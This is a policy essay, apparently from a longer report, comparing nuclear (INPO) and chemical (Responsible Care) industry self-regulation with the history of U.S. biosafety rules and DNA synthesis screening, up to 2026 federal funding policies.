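American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO's founding. By 2011 they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year, and the National Commission reported that collective radiation accident rates had fallen by a factor of six since the 1980s. For 2025 the NRC, the federal regulator, placed 90 of 95 operating reactors in its top performance category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The NRC's grading is at least independent of INPO's.

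INPO's share of the improvement is hard to isolate because every utility joined, leaving no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s, which gave owners more reason to keep reactors running. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, describes a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and associated its work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model had to assume how the plants would have performed without INPO. The Peach Bottom letter is better evidence of INPO's influence on management, but it covers only one company.

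In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. The lining held, but the corrosion had gone on for years at a plant whose owner belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with full legal powers, missed the corrosion too, and had even let the plant run for some weeks past the date by which its staff had wanted an inspection. INPO can fairly be defended against the charge that it did worse than the state, but a second inspector adds much less protection if it is likely to miss the same things as the first.

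INPO's grades are also secret, so people living near a plant cannot find out how it scored. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO defends the secrecy by saying that staff speak more freely when their words will not appear in a newspaper, and that it reports serious problems to the NRC anyway. Candour probably does matter, because inspectors learn a great deal from operators who admit mistakes. But Philadelphia Electric's managers resisted INPO for three years while its criticisms stayed largely private. INPO could publish its grades after a few years, which would let researchers compare them with later accidents and breakdowns without identifying the current worst plant.

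### Responsible Care

Chemical companies began policing one another for much the same reason as the utilities. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000), and the public rarely distinguished one company from another. Nash, who compared trade associations' environmental codes, found that associations impose them only in industries that the public or the government considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

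The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1989. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. A member had to reduce its waste continuously, for instance, but chose how much and by what means. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have satisfied the rule. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes when King and Lenox wrote.

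Supporters expected such a programme to work through embarrassment at industry meetings, new professional norms and the exchange of good practice. Sceptics expected three problems, which Lenox (2004) later discussed together in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members may adopt the code without doing the work it requires (moral hazard), and any firm may benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the expense to others (free riding).

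King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the federal Toxic Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and added up each plant's emissions:

E = Σ (w × e)

Here *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that a plant released and *w* is its toxicity weight. The weight was based on how much of the chemical must spill before a firm has to take emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant was dirty for its kind if it emitted more than this and clean if it emitted less.

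Firms were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were large, well known or focused on chemicals, or if their plants polluted more than similar plants. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. In one of their models, members improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant.

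Because dirtier firms were more likely to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members might understate the programme's effect. A firm with old equipment may struggle to cut emissions with or without a code. In their 2013 study *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. If local pressure in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there, for instance, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but a Dow plant in Louisiana doesn't become cleaner as a direct result. They could then compare plants whose owners had joined for such outside reasons with similar plants whose owners had not.

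In a manuscript version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee (a rough proxy for pollution per unit of output) relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its air pollution by 6 per cent a year, so joining offset roughly a year's progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found that the firms that joined were mostly ones that had more difficulty cutting pollution. Correcting for this should have made the programme look better, but they still found no average benefit.

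The correction works only if what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it in Louisiana, and a company with a good engineering department might well share such lessons across states. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on this assumption. Neither study measured accidents, which are too rare for this kind of analysis, though an accident prompted the programme. If members passed good practice on to suppliers and customers, comparing members with non-members would also miss some of the benefit. Even so, the two studies used different methods and both found that joining the programme did not make a firm cut its pollution faster.

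The industry replied that it had replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But the data in both studies end before outside certification began in 2002, so they cannot show whether certification reduced pollution. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because an auditor can pass a company for having a waste-reduction system without checking how much waste it has cut.

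### What separates the two programmes

The difference between the programmes comes down to two comparisons of cost. Suppose one firm's failure would cost each of the *n* other firms an amount *L*, and joint policing costs *K* a year and reduces the yearly chance of failure by Δ*p*. Policing benefits the other firms when

nLΔp > K

Like Viscusi and Zeckhauser's cost-minded firm, an inspected firm fixes a problem when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of the repair. Here the penalty is whatever its peers can bring about, and any money the repair saves reduces its cost. The utilities had good reason to think policing one another was worth the cost, and after Bhopal the large chemical companies probably did too. The two industries' programmes differed more in whether an individual member had reason to comply.

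INPO's inspectors spend weeks examining a plant, whereas before 2002 the chemical association read reports that companies wrote about themselves. Utilities could admit inspectors from other companies more easily because in 1979 most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so a visitor from another utility was rarely a rival for customers. Chemical companies compete directly and guard their processes. The head of the American offshore drilling regulator warned the National Commission that oil companies might resist peer inspections that could expose confidential technology.

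The penalties also differed greatly. Chemical companies that defied Responsible Care risked expulsion from a trade association, but they could make chemicals without belonging to it. In 1990, only about 130 of the roughly 1,500 firms in King and Lenox's sample were members. A utility that defied INPO risked higher premiums and the loss of its insurance, and in a serious case the NRC could keep its plant closed.

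INPO's advice may also pay for itself, because preventing an emergency shutdown saves a utility money as well as reducing risk. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple shutdown costs a plant about $10 million. By contrast, many measures to cut toxic emissions save a chemical company little and mostly benefit its neighbours.

INPO also doesn't have to lobby for the industry in Washington, because a separate trade body does that. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, by contrast, ran Responsible Care while trying to protect its members from regulation. The National Commission saw the same conflict at the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards and lobbied against government ones. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

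The nuclear and chemical programmes differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply lessons from INPO to another industry, as *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) does for AI.

### The reactor start-ups of 2026

Dozens of nuclear start-ups offer a partial test. They want to build reactors, many of them small and of unfamiliar design. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year. An adviser to another company, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

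The comparison of penalty and cost would predict their reluctance. The pilot companies are building under the department's authorisation, so for now they can avoid the NRC licensing routes whose training rule leads reactor owners to INPO. If another company's accident turned the public against nuclear power, an established utility could lose a fleet of profitable reactors, while a start-up that has never sold electricity would mainly lose its investors' money. Start-ups also compete directly for customers and capital, and Place told Gallier that INPO was negotiating non-disclosure agreements with some of them so that they could talk at all. INPO's experience with large water-cooled reactors may also be less useful to a company building another kind, though Place argued that human error and much of the non-nuclear equipment would be familiar.

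If start-ups weigh costs in this way, they should become more willing to join as they approach commercial operation and need licences and insurance. TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, received its NRC construction permit in March 2026. In July it became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It plans to apply for an operating licence through one of the routes to which the training rule applies. INPO says that every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has remained a member, so TerraPower followed the usual pattern. A single company is weak evidence, and the reluctant start-ups may still join once they have more than designs.

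The NRC may become less of a threat. In February 2026 its staff proposed changes that could cut direct inspection hours at a typical plant by 38 per cent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans to reduce inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's. But part of INPO's influence comes from the NRC's power to act on what it learns. With fewer NRC inspections, most utilities would still have their premiums and shared liability to think about, but a company as stubborn as Philadelphia Electric would have less reason to fear that the regulator would find out what its peers already knew.

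## How did laboratory rules for dangerous biology come about?

Most laboratories that work with dangerous microbes in the United States do not need a federal licence, whereas commercial nuclear reactors do. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance, with no overarching law on laboratory safety that carries enforceable penalties. The government mainly imposes safety rules as conditions of research grants. This arrangement dates from the 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria.

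### The moratorium of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, told a summer school in Sicily about his plan to combine DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. By his account in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people discussed the hazards until midnight. The usual host bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and critics feared that an altered strain might spread cancer genes. Berg postponed putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria. But in 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much simpler technique, and one scientist's caution could no longer do much to prevent such experiments.

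The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to form a committee, and in July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter in *Science*. They asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They advised that work with other animal DNA "not be undertaken lightly", as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts.

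Every laboratory observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Few laboratories had the technique yet, and many of the scientists best placed to use it, including Cohen and Boyer, had signed the letter. The biologists gave up more than the physicists of 1940, who had withheld papers but continued their experiments, though the moratorium lasted only some months and covered a narrow field. The signatories had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. NIH did so in October 1974, so the government was involved before the scientists had agreed on any rules.

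### How Asilomar matched containment to hazard

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Nobody had measured the danger they had come to discuss, so they agreed to rank experiments from minimal to high risk by informed guesswork, and to require stronger containment for the higher ranks. DNA from mammals ranked above DNA from cold-blooded animals, for example, because it seemed more likely to carry viruses that could infect people.

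Physical containment ranged from a ban on eating in the laboratory to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live anywhere else. If a laboratory handles *N* bacteria a year, a fraction *e* of them escape, and a fraction *s* of those survive outside, the expected number of survivors is

N × e × s

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory handles 10 billion bacteria a year and one in 10,000 escapes, which makes a million escapes. If one in 100 of those survives, the laboratory releases 10,000 living bacteria a year, but if only one in 100 million survives, it releases one every hundred years. Using bacteria that rarely survive outside the laboratory also protects the public when a technician forgets to close a door.

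The participants ruled out a few experiments, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, because no available containment seemed good enough. On the evening before the final session, lawyers explained that an infected technician could sue the scientists and their universities. The next day all but a few participants approved the organisers' statement. Loke lists James Watson, Cohen and Boyer among the opponents, although all three had signed the 1974 letter.

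### The guidelines of 1976

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and specified a combination for each kind of permitted experiment. A laboratory could sometimes make up for a lower level of one with a higher level of the other. To copy DNA from primates, for instance, it could use weakened bacteria in the strictest type of room, or a weakened strain that had passed more tests in the next strictest type.

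The scientist in charge assessed the hazard first. A committee at the university then checked the laboratory and the training of its staff, and NIH reviewed the proposed containment before releasing any money. The national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee considered difficult cases and advised NIH's director on revising the rules. The university committee was a regulatory intermediary with an obvious weakness, because the university appointed the people who checked its own scientists. From 1978 the government required these committees to include outsiders.

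NIH made compliance with its recombinant DNA rules a condition of its grants, which gave it some influence even abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in patients in Israel and Italy without the approval those rules required. NIH had no authority over the foreign hospitals, but it took away some of his grants.

### Firms, Cambridge and Congress

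Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. Companies funded by investors had no grants to lose if they broke the guidelines, but many promised to follow them anyway, and in 1980 NIH opened a voluntary scheme that protected their trade secrets. Firms that wanted to grow altered bacteria in batches of more than ten litres, as drug makers must, asked the national committee for approval they did not legally need. They had good reason to cooperate, because they would later need Food and Drug Administration approval for their products.

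Congress had also considered making the rules compulsory. Members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, after a federal committee concluded that existing laws could not cover all private research. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission with a majority of non-scientists. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against it. Meanwhile, new evidence suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut, and that bacteria sometimes pick up DNA from other species in nature. Kennedy withdrew his support in September 1977, and none of the other bills became law.

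Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted sooner. When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory in 1976, the city council halted the riskier work and the city appointed a review board of eight residents, including a nun who helped run a hospital, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research under NIH's rules with a few extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council made these requirements law for everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. A few other towns and two states followed, but a firm could still avoid such laws by setting up elsewhere. Britain covered both companies and universities through national workplace safety regulations, which from 1978 required anyone doing genetic manipulation to notify the authorities.

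### Was Asilomar a success?

Scientists and NIH produced working rules less than two years after the moratorium letter, while Congress never passed a law. Research resumed, NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 as evidence came in, and no recombinant DNA experiment under them is known to have caused an outbreak. According to Loke, the scientists acted largely to avoid regulation by outsiders.

The lack of outbreaks is limited evidence that the rules worked. Later research suggested that most of the experiments had never been very dangerous, so much looser rules might have produced the same record. Asilomar is stronger evidence that scientists can agree on precautions before anyone is hurt and drop them when they prove unnecessary.

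Critics objected to who attended and what they discussed. *A Controversy On Tape* describes wider questions about the technique, such as whether moving genes between species was ethical and whether it would lead to the genetic engineering of people. The organisers excluded these questions and the topic of biological weapons, and limited the discussion to laboratory safety. They invited journalists but gave the general public no part in the decision. Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

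The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, because people who would never have agreed about altering embryos could agree about air filters. But the scientists were also deciding how much risk their neighbours should bear, and they could have consulted those neighbours. When Cambridge's residents were consulted, they settled on rules close to NIH's own, so consultation might have hindered research less than the scientists feared. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was then building a secret programme to engineer pathogens, though a meeting of biologists could hardly have stopped it.

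### Select agents and the H5N1 papers

Fear of biological weapons eventually led to rules with criminal penalties. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress required laboratories that held listed organisms and toxins, called select agents, to register with the government, secure their stocks and put staff through background checks. The law applies to private laboratories too. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported that the rules of December 2002 would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement in 2003.

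The authorities have used these powers. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in the laboratory, which the university did not report. A small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, found out by requesting records. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped all of the university's select agent work, and the university later agreed to pay $1 million. But the select agent programme covers only listed agents, so a scientist who makes an unlisted virus more dangerous may fall outside it.

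In 2011 two groups with NIH funding, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, reported making versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but rarely spread from person to person. A federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details, though it could not compel them to. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* recounts that flu researchers voluntarily halted such work for a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and supported publishing one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government made the Rotterdam group obtain an export licence before sending its paper abroad.

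The Rotterdam paper's lead scientist had already described the results at a conference before the American board saw the paper. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization argued that oversight must already have failed if a problem is first noticed at a journal.

American officials therefore tried to catch risky projects earlier. A 2012 policy covered dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose results others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. It applied to seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins, and a second policy extended it to research institutions in 2014. Scientists first identified such work. A committee at their institution then weighed its risks and benefits and, if necessary, drew up a plan to reduce the risks.

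### The funding pause and the reviews that followed

In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, a type of gain-of-function research. The pause lasted until December 2017. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services then began reviewing proposed experiments likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens before agencies funded the work.

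But the panel saw only the proposals that funding agencies sent it. It reviewed a handful and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025). NIH had to both promote research and decide which of its own projects needed stricter review, a conflict much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

The arrangement became a political issue after the covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan, where NIH had paid for work on bat coronaviruses through an American non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. NIH had decided the work did not need the panel's review. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed. NIH later asked the Wuhan Institute of Virology for laboratory records but did not get them, and it could not enter the building or seize the notebooks. In response, the department barred the institute from American funding for ten years.

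In May 2024 the White House merged the rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens into one policy. It covered more experiments than before but was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Funding agencies still decided which projects needed the strictest review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### The executive order and its replacement policy

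On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy and 180 days to produce a strategy for dangerous research that receives no federal funding, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. A separate clause covered DNA order screening. Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

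The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It keeps the seven kinds of experiment from 2012 almost unchanged, including those that make an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. But it drops the list of agents, so it can apply to any microbe or biological toxin. It also bans funding for the most dangerous research, for which earlier policies had only required extra review.

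The government will not fund research that has a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. It may fund research with only the potential for such an outcome, defined as a "non-trivial likelihood", if a review concludes that the work falls outside the ban. A project's funding may therefore depend on the difference between these two terms, but the policy doesn't quantify either. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, thinks the result could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful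 research.

Under the new policy, scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps to assess it, and a single federal body advises the funding agency. That body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that report no concern. Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. A false declaration could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

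The single review body should make it harder for an agency to approve its own projects without careful review. But the agencies create the body and do not have to follow its advice. Reason observed in 2025 that independent oversight outside the funding department would need an act of Congress.

The body was due to be created by 18 October 2026, and the agencies' detailed guidance was due by 17 November. Neither appears to have been announced by mid-November. NIH told grant holders in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the flagged projects would stay on hold until its own requirements were in place. The 2025 suspension therefore still governed those projects, although the 2024 policy formally had a successor.

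### What funding conditions can reach

A research institution that considers only money treats a grant condition as a cost-minded firm treats any other rule, except that the penalty is lost funding. A university that received $400 million a year in federal life-science funding could lose $2 billion from a five-year ban. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of that penalty is an expected loss of $2 million, more than many research projects are worth. The university's lawyers may well tell a tuberculosis researcher to study something else. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. A company that neither receives federal money nor plans to seek it doesn't face this penalty.

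Grant conditions can, however, cover research that the government does not pay for, if the same institution receives federal money for something else. The July policy requires such institutions to report dangerous privately funded work every year. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) goes further. Its draft rules would replace the guidelines that began in 1976 and cover all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. They would also cover natural pathogens, whereas the current guidelines deal only with recombinant and synthetic genetic material. Institutions would have to post their incident reports on a public website, so a group like the Sunshine Project would not need to make a records request. NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October.

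Presidents can also change grant conditions without Congress, so the rules are quick to introduce and easy to undo. The 2024 policy barely outlasted the administration that wrote it. A funding ban also does not compensate people harmed by an escaped microbe, and laboratories have no equivalent of the shared liability scheme for nuclear reactors.

The July policy acknowledged in its first footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require new legislation. A strategy for privately funded research was due in November 2025, but the policy promised only that a working group would explore the options. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, still described the plan that way on 17 November. In the meantime, the policy "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar safeguards and warned that not doing so might count against them in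 later funding applications.

State legislatures can act without waiting for Congress. In 2023 Florida banned research likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens, whoever funds it. As with the Cambridge ordinance, a laboratory can escape the ban by moving.

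## How did DNA synthesis screening move from company practice to federal policy?

DNA synthesis screening takes place when someone orders DNA, one step before laboratory rules, which take effect once a scientist has dangerous material. A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence, the order of its chemical letters, to a company that builds the molecule and ships it. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. One of them told the New York Times that the experiment was a warning about terrorism, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026).

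No American law requires companies to screen their orders, though a company that sends certain sequences to the wrong customer may break select agent rules or export controls. Many companies screen anyway. They wrote the first rules themselves, the government followed with voluntary guidance, and an international committee added a technical standard. On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding.

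### What a provider checks

A DNA synthesis provider checks both the sequence and the customer. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes this screening from inside a synthesis company. The company compares the order with known pathogens and toxins. If something looks worrying, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Most matches are innocent, since vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses and harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. Someone with training in biology often has to make the final judgement.

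Expert review of orders has become more expensive relative to the price of synthetic DNA. Suppose, for illustration, that one order in 100 needs a $200 review, which adds $2 to the average order. If the price of an order falls from $200 to $20, that $2 rises from 1 per cent of the price to 10 per cent. A company that skips the review can undercut its rivals or deliver faster. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, call this a collective action problem.

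One lax company weakens everyone else's screening, because a customer whom one company turns away can try another. The public therefore depends on every company that sells DNA, whereas people living near a reactor depend mainly on its operator. If a company reports a refusal, the authorities have a chance to find the customer before another company fills the order. But companies are reluctant to report customers, because customers expect them to protect trade secrets.

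### The standards war of 2009

DNA synthesis companies had several reasons to write screening rules before anyone required them to. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to make the smallpox virus without authorisation. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and manufacturers worried that filling an ordinary order might involve them in a serious felony. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter, using an invented company name, had a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, and the story embarrassed the industry.

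That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to agree on security practices and lobby for sensible regulation. The consortium worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2007, five German companies formed a separate group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). Its draft code of conduct called for software to compare each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, and for human experts to assess the closest match.

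In July 2009 the German group said it would release the final code in November. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, then proposed a cheaper standard. Their software would compare orders with a prepared list of dangerous sequences, and no expert would review the results. The journal *Nature* called the contest a "standards war". Critics said the new method was less effective than what many companies already did, and the two companies had withdrawn their proposal by September.

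The IASB finished its code on 3 November. On 19 November GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with its own protocol. The industry still had two standards, but they were now very similar, and both required expert review.

Loke attributes some of the pressure for screening to anchor firms, large buyers or sellers that can impose a standard on others. Big pharmaceutical companies bought a lot of DNA and did not want a scandal, so they pressed manufacturers to screen orders and customers. Four manufacturers also controlled 80 per cent of the market, so a few agreements could cover most sales. Companies that already paid for expert review had a commercial reason to oppose a standard that would let rivals skip it. The evidence doesn't show which pressure mattered most in those few weeks of 2009.

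The concentrated market made agreement easier, but it did not solve the problem of providers with lax screening. A pharmaceutical company can insist that its own supplier screen orders, but it has no influence over a small manufacturer that sells to other customers.

### The guidance of 2010

In December 2006 the federal government's biosecurity advisory board recommended mandatory common standards and proposed tying federal research money to the use of compliant suppliers. The White House put a comparable policy into effect almost twenty years later. An interagency group that began work in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and needed no new regulatory machinery. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argued for "soft" governance because regulations are slow to write and hard to change as technology develops.

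The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft screening guidance eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), reports that the draft received 22 responses. The legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the guidance as the world's first national screening guidance. HHS asked companies to verify every customer's identity, look for signs of misuse, screen orders for pathogens and toxins already controlled by law, contact the FBI about concerns they could not resolve, and keep records for eight years. Compliance was voluntary, including for scientists with federal grants.

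Loke finds it strange that the guidance was weaker than either private standard. Some people in the industry also thought HHS had set a lower standard than companies had already accepted. The criticism is fairest for sequence screening, because HHS rejected a more demanding comparison that would have needed more expert staff. But HHS gave companies more help than the IGSC did in spotting suspicious customers, and the IGSC's list of worrying sequences, like the HHS guidance, was limited to regulated agents. HHS also wanted a text that companies anywhere could adopt without unnecessary cost, whereas the IGSC wrote its protocol for companies that had chosen to join.

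Commenters asked HHS for a government database of dangerous sequences. The department replied that nobody could yet compile a consistent one that went beyond the agents the law already covered. A 2010 National Academies study found that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. The government therefore left companies to build their own databases.

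In 2015 a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most companies followed the guidance voluntarily. It added that federal grant holders made up a large part of the American market, so requiring them to use compliant suppliers would give companies a strong incentive to screen. In 2022 California imposed a similar requirement on its state university system, which had to buy synthetic genes only from providers with safeguards. A broader bill in Maryland, which would have fined uncertified providers up to $1,000 a day, failed in 2021. Its opponents argued that screening needed federal rules, not a patchwork of state ones.

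### The industry protocol and the ISO standard

The companies revised their protocol more often than the government revised its guidance. By the second version, in 2017, IGSC members shared a database of regulated pathogens that they had to update every year. They promised to supply DNA from those pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. The third version, in September 2024, placed restrictions on sales to resellers who would not identify the final user.

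HHS began considering a revision of its screening guidance in 2018, let the work lapse, and restarted it in 2020. It received 15 comments totalling 220 pages that year and another 26 comments on a draft in 2022, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. The final guidance of October 2023 covered RNA as well as DNA, and included harmful sequences from organisms that no law regulated. It asked customers, resellers and equipment makers to take precautions, and advised on benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make their own DNA.

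The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, led the American experts on an ISO committee. In 2024 ISO published ISO 20688-2, a quality standard for synthetic genes. Manufacturers that follow it must screen for sequences with harmful functions, identify their customers, and check that what customers say about themselves fits their orders. The standard is voluntary and covers only double-stranded DNA, but companies in other countries may accept an international standard more readily than a rule from the US government.

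Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that American purchasing rules should build on the ISO standard, because providers would then want one certificate that every country recognised. They also warn that a screening mandate could become a formality without reliable ways to measure whether the software works. NIST has spent several years developing such measurements. An industry group began defining dangerous sequences and preparing test sets in 2024 but had not issued any by June 2026.

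Independent tests so far give some reason for concern. In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA that the researchers considered a security risk, and twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the study misleading, saying that its members had screened the orders correctly and that the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If so, the test is weaker evidence of how the companies would treat a stranger, though it still raises doubts about whether they trust well-known institutions too much. In a 2025 test, some screening tools missed harmful proteins that researchers had redesigned with AI, and after a software update the tools still missed 3 per cent.

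Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wants 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. It also wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). That could still leave nearly a fifth of providers without full screening.

### The 2024 framework and its suspension

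In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the White House science office to turn the screening advice into a funding requirement. The office published its framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. From 26 April 2025, scientists with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed the framework. A company qualified by declaring that it followed the framework, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security kept a list of companies that had made the declaration.

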